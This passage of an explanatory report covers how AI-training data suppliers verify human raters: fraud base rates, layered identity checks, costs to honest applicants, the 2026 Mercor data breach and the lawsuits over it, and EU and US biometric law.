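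Suppliers rarely know how common fraud is. They can estimate it from the share of applicants that a check flags, but the estimate is sensitive to errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. With the error rates above, a flag rate of 9.25% implies that 5% of applicants are fraudulent. If the check actually flags 8% of honest people instead of 5%, the same flag rate implies that only about 1.5% of applicants are fraudulent. A supplier that relies on a vendor's false-alarm rate could therefore overestimate fraud by a factor of about three.

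### Adding another check

Suppose the supplier adds a second check with the same error rates, and the errors of the two checks are independent. The supplier can reject only people who fail both checks, or anyone who fails at least one.

| Rule | Fraudulent applicants caught, of 500 | Honest applicants rejected, of 9,500 | Honest share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 450 | 475 | 51% |
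| Reject people who fail both | 405 | 24 | 6% |
| Reject people who fail either | 495 | 926 | 65% |

Compared with using one check, rejecting only people who fail both spares 451 honest applicants but lets in 45 more fraudulent ones. It is cheaper than rejecting people who fail either, because only the 925 people who fail the first check have to take the second. Rejecting people who fail either check catches 45 more fraudulent applicants than one check would but rejects 451 more honest ones, or about ten for each extra fraudulent applicant caught. That is too many for ratings of a chatbot's tone, but it may be acceptable for access to dangerous material, especially if people who fail lose only that project and keep their accounts.

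### Checks that fail for the same reason

A second check adds much less when its mistakes have the same cause as the first check's. Suppose half of the 500 fraudulent applicants have rented accounts whose real owners pass identity checks for them. A document and face check that catches 90% of the others will stop 225 people. If the supplier buys a similar check from another company and rejects anyone who fails either, it will catch about 22 more. All 250 applicants with rented accounts will still get through, and the number of honest people rejected will rise from 475 to 926.

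Random face checks during the work would be more useful here because they test something different. At the earlier rate of 5% of sessions, they would catch about 238 of the 250 renters over sixty sessions if the owners were never available, and about 113 if the owners could appear for four in five checks.

The people trading these accounts also expect document checks. AlgorithmWatch describes an advertisement for such accounts that included a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard, presumably to prove that the account had already been approved. More checks at sign-up would not have made that account less attractive to a buyer.

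Honest people can also fail several checks for a single reason. Suppose 200 of the 475 honest applicants in the example failed because their passports and tax records show different surnames. They will probably also fail a credential check that compares names. Rejecting only people who fail both checks would then exclude about 214 honest people instead of 24. Many of the 214 would be women who changed their names when they married. The supplier should ask these applicants for a different kind of evidence, such as a marriage certificate or a call to a former employer.

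The FBI's advice to combine many weak signals therefore works best when the signals come from different sources. It is hard to defeat a passport check, a university's confirmation and a supervised trial task with the same method, but one method could defeat three companies' checks of the same passport photograph.

### An order of checks

It is usually cheapest to start with checks that cost little and turn many people away. Suppose an automated exam costs $1 per applicant and 60% fail, while a document check costs $2. Giving 10,000 people the exam first and checking the documents of the 4,000 who pass costs $18,000. Checking documents first costs about $29,000 and requires 10,000 people to hand over a passport instead of 4,000.

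To make it harder for one person to pass the exam under several names, the supplier can take a photograph during it, compare that with the face in the later identity check, and delete the photographs of people who fail. A sensible order for specialist work would be:

1. Confirm a phone number and look for obvious duplicates.
2. Give a short exam on the subject, with a limit on retakes.
3. Check the documents and faces of people who pass, before they see any confidential material.
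4. Confirm credentials with the issuer and review a trial task.
5. Use gold items, audits and random face checks during the work.
6. Look for collusion and AI substitution before training on the labels.

Ordinary questions about style need fewer of these steps. An identity check and some easy gold items would probably be enough, and a degree check would exclude people whose preferences matter just as much. If the raters are meant to represent the public, the supplier should drop the exam and spend more on the duplicate search.

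People who work on dangerous material or review others' labels should have their identity checked in person, be audited more often, and use a computer that the supplier controls. The supplier can apply these measures when a rater moves to such work, so the thousands of people who only compare holiday itineraries don't have to go through them. Capping the number of labels each person can give limits the damage from anyone who still gets through.

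### What honest raters pay

Applicants bear much of the burden of verification. If 10,000 people each spend an hour on an unpaid exam and 4,000 pass, the other 6,000 have spent 6,000 hours for nothing. Those who pass may then have to do an interview and a trial task, sometimes for a project that ends a few weeks later.

Monitoring can also expose private information about people who never agreed to it. ComplianceHub.Wiki, an unsigned compliance site, summarises a Texas lawsuit alleging that Mercor made contractors run Insightful, a program that took random screenshots while they worked. According to the complaint, the screenshots captured medical data, bank details, source code and lawyers' confidential messages. The allegations are unproven, but a lawyer who rates contracts in the evening may have a client's file open in another window, and neither she nor the supplier has any right to share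 it.

Wrong accusations also harm raters. The Scale AI files that anyone with the link could open included spreadsheets about thousands of contractors. TechRepublic reports that these spreadsheets listed personal Gmail addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks" and another "move all cheating taskers". Other documents recorded disputes over pay and named contractors who had been "mistakenly banned".

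The last of these shows that Scale AI knew it had banned some people by mistake. The report gives neither the number of mistaken bans nor the total, so it is unclear how often this happened. The evidence behind the word "cheating" is also unclear. An employer who found a contractor's address beside that word could not tell whether the person had sold answers or failed a bad gold item.

### Review before rejection

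Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*, also reports complaints about dismissals without clear reasons. A rater who doesn't know why their account was closed can't tell which evidence to send, such as a marriage certificate, a boarding pass, or drafts of an explanation that software mistook for AI writing.

Suppliers have some reason to be vague about failed checks, since a detailed explanation also tells cheats what to change. But they could name the kind of check that failed without revealing its threshold. For example, an honest person could respond to "Your face didn't match your document on 3 May", and the message would tell someone using a rented account almost nothing new.

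The base-rate example also supports reviewing people before rejecting them. Suppose a reviewer spends half an hour on each of the 925 flagged applicants, clears 90% of the honest ones, and wrongly clears 20% of the fraudulent ones. The supplier then rejects 360 fraudulent applicants and about 47 honest ones, and the reviews take about 460 hours. If the supplier instead rejects all 925 and waits for appeals, and only half of the honest ones appeal, about 261 honest people stay excluded. The reviewer should have had no part in the original decision and should look at new evidence, because repeating the same check will often repeat the same mistake.

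Internal appeals matter more when raters have trouble reaching a court. In June 2026, Mercor asked a federal judge in Texas to send a proposed class action over workers' employment status to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). A banned rater who had signed a similar arbitration agreement might face the same obstacle, though this case isn't about bans.

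### Excluding whole countries

Following Scale AI's guidelines for rejecting contributors from countries such as Kenya and Egypt seems to take little work compared with hundreds of hours of review. Suppose 1,000 people apply from a country where fraud is unusually common, at 20%. The check in the example would catch 180 of the 200 fraudulent applicants and flag 40 of the 800 honest ones. Blocking the country would stop at most 20 more fraudulent applicants but exclude another 760 honest ones.

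The block might not stop even those 20, who can disguise their location or rent an account in another country. Honest people who won't do this lose the work, so dishonest people may make up a higher share of the raters who remain from that country. The developer also loses people who could judge whether an answer makes sense in Nairobi or Cairo.

Sanctions law requires suppliers to exclude some countries. Elsewhere, it would be fairer to respond to an unusually high fraud rate with more review, and to check whether the rate is really high or the software handles that country's documents badly.

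### The Mercor breach

Raters also have to trust the supplier with whatever they submit. In March 2026, intruders stole data from Mercor after attacking LiteLLM, a free tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI services. Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) that a hacking group called TeamPCP had planted code in LiteLLM that harvested login credentials. LiteLLM's maintainers removed the code within hours, but it had already reached many companies, and Mercor told Nolan it was "one of thousands" affected.

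Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter dated 25 June to the people affected, confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal information. In a public statement also dated 25 June, Mercor (2026) described those affected as "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, without giving a number. It also said there was no evidence that anyone had used the data fraudulently, and that the breach had not affected employees' data.

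The attackers claimed much more. Lapsus$, an extortion group, said it had up to four terabytes, and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by a law firm that is suing Mercor and looking for more clients, gives a breakdown based on press reports:

- about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including CVs and US Social Security numbers
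- about 3 terabytes of video and identity checks, including recorded interviews and government documents
- about 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data

Extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, and the published samples support only a small part of this list. But Mercor's wording doesn't rule out a large breach. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* describes a lawsuit on behalf of more than 40,000 people. That would be about 0.8% of five million, so both descriptions could be true.

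Contractors filed at least four class actions against Mercor in federal court in Northern California in April, according to HR Dive. They accuse the company of negligence and breach of an implied contract, among other things. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports at least seven suits by 23 April. One suit alleges that Mercor did not encrypt sensitive data or require a second proof of identity at login. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported since.

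Mercor may also have lost a large customer because of the breach. Teiss reports that Meta ended its work with Mercor after a security review. Mercor said in its June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Teiss's report unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

### Why stolen faces weaken later checks

Mercor offered the people affected 24 months of credit monitoring. That can help with a stolen tax number, but a person's face can't be replaced and will still identify them long after the monitoring ends. The letter also explains how to freeze a credit file, but to do this victims may have to send yet another company, the credit bureau, their Social Security number, five years of addresses and a copy of an identity document.

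If the thieves did take interviews and documents, they have most of what a remote identity check requires. The document shows a real name and number, which match official records. The interview shows the same person's face from several angles as they talk, which is useful for generating a video of them. One theft could therefore help an impostor pass the document, record and face checks, which a supplier might have counted as three independent defences.

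Biometric Update quotes Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, as saying that criminals don't need to build their own collections of faces when they can wait for someone else to lose one. Colman has a commercial interest in alarming people, but his reasoning is sound. The harm also extends beyond Mercor, because criminals may be able to use the same face to open an account at a bank or another supplier.

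A check for duplicate accounts may exclude the victim of identity theft. If an impostor registers first with a stolen passport, the real owner will look like a duplicate when she applies. When two accounts match, a supplier should therefore investigate both and not assume that the older one is genuine.

Some checks are harder to defeat with stolen files. A photograph of a passport doesn't contain the signed data on its chip, so a thief with only the image can't pass a check that reads the chip. Meeting in person and sending a code to an address that a regulator already holds also give more protection. Suppliers that rely on a selfie and a photographed licence are the most vulnerable to other companies' breaches.

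### Legal limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data used to identify a person. It can apply to an American supplier that monitors people in the EU. The supplier needs a specific legal ground to use this data, such as explicit consent, which must be freely given. It is doubtful that consent is free when refusing means losing the work, so offering an alternative, such as a live call with a trained agent, would be safer. The regulation also requires companies to collect no more data than they need, delete it when they no longer need it, and in most cases let people contest important decisions made by software alone.

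The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for the platforms it covers. They may compare a worker's face with an earlier image of the same person, but they may not identify workers by searching a database of faces, which rules out face searches for duplicate accounts. A human must decide whether to close an account, the worker must receive written reasons, and a worker who asks for a review must get an answer within two weeks. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

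The United States has no general federal law on biometric data, so the rules vary by state, and Illinois has some of the strictest. Before a company scans someone's face there, it must explain in writing why and for how long it will keep the scan, and get a written release. It must delete the scan when the purpose has been met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. If a supplier scanned 10,000 people in Illinois without a release, negligence alone could cost it $10 million.

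A federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, governs background checks and is among the laws Hausfeld's suit relies on. It requires employers to show people their background report before rejecting them because of it, so that they can correct mistakes. Some courts have held that this protection doesn't cover independent contractors, which most raters are.

### Verifying while storing less

The simplest way to reduce the harm from a breach is to hold fewer documents. By Mercor's own figures, only about 0.6% of its experts work through its platform each week. A supplier with such a small share of its experts working could wait to ask for a passport until it has work to offer.

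A supplier can also delete images of identity documents soon after checking them, and keep only the result, the date and the method. Suppose it checks 10,000 people a month. After four years it will hold the documents of 480,000 people if it keeps everything, but only 30,000 if it deletes them after three months. Once the images are deleted, though, the supplier can't compare old passports with a forgery discovered later or look again at a disputed decision. Keeping images longer for people under review would solve part of this problem.

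Tax records are harder to avoid, but a supplier normally needs only one form from each contractor. In one of the Mercor suits, a contractor says that for a year she submitted a tax form with her personal details every time she received new work.

The supplier can find duplicates without storing passport numbers by keeping a digest of each number, which is always the same for the same passport. An ordinary digest gives little protection, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a thief can compute the digest of every one. The supplier should therefore mix a secret key into the calculation and store the key on a separate system. A thief who steals the digests then learns almost nothing unless they also get the key, which would let them recover the numbers.

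Faces are harder because two images of the same person are never identical, so an ordinary digest won't match. The supplier can avoid storing faces by leaving the face data on the rater's phone, which unlocks a signing key when it recognises them. But phone owners can often add another person's face or fingerprint, so someone renting out an account could enrol the renter. The gain in privacy is probably worth that risk for ordinary work, but for sensitive work the supplier may need to keep a reference image, encrypted and separate from names, until the rater leaves the project.

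A supplier can also pay a specialist company to do the checks and send back only a yes or no. This keeps documents off the supplier's systems, and a specialist may guard them better, but it puts many suppliers' documents in one place. HR Dive notes that DISA Global Solutions, a background-screening company, disclosed a breach in early 2025 that affected more than 3.3 million people. The contract should require the specialist to delete the documents too.

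Credentials that reveal only the necessary facts, such as one that shows a doctor is currently licensed without giving a home address, would avoid more of this storage than any deletion policy. Until universities and regulators widely issue these credentials, suppliers will have to keep handling documents that contain much more information than they need.
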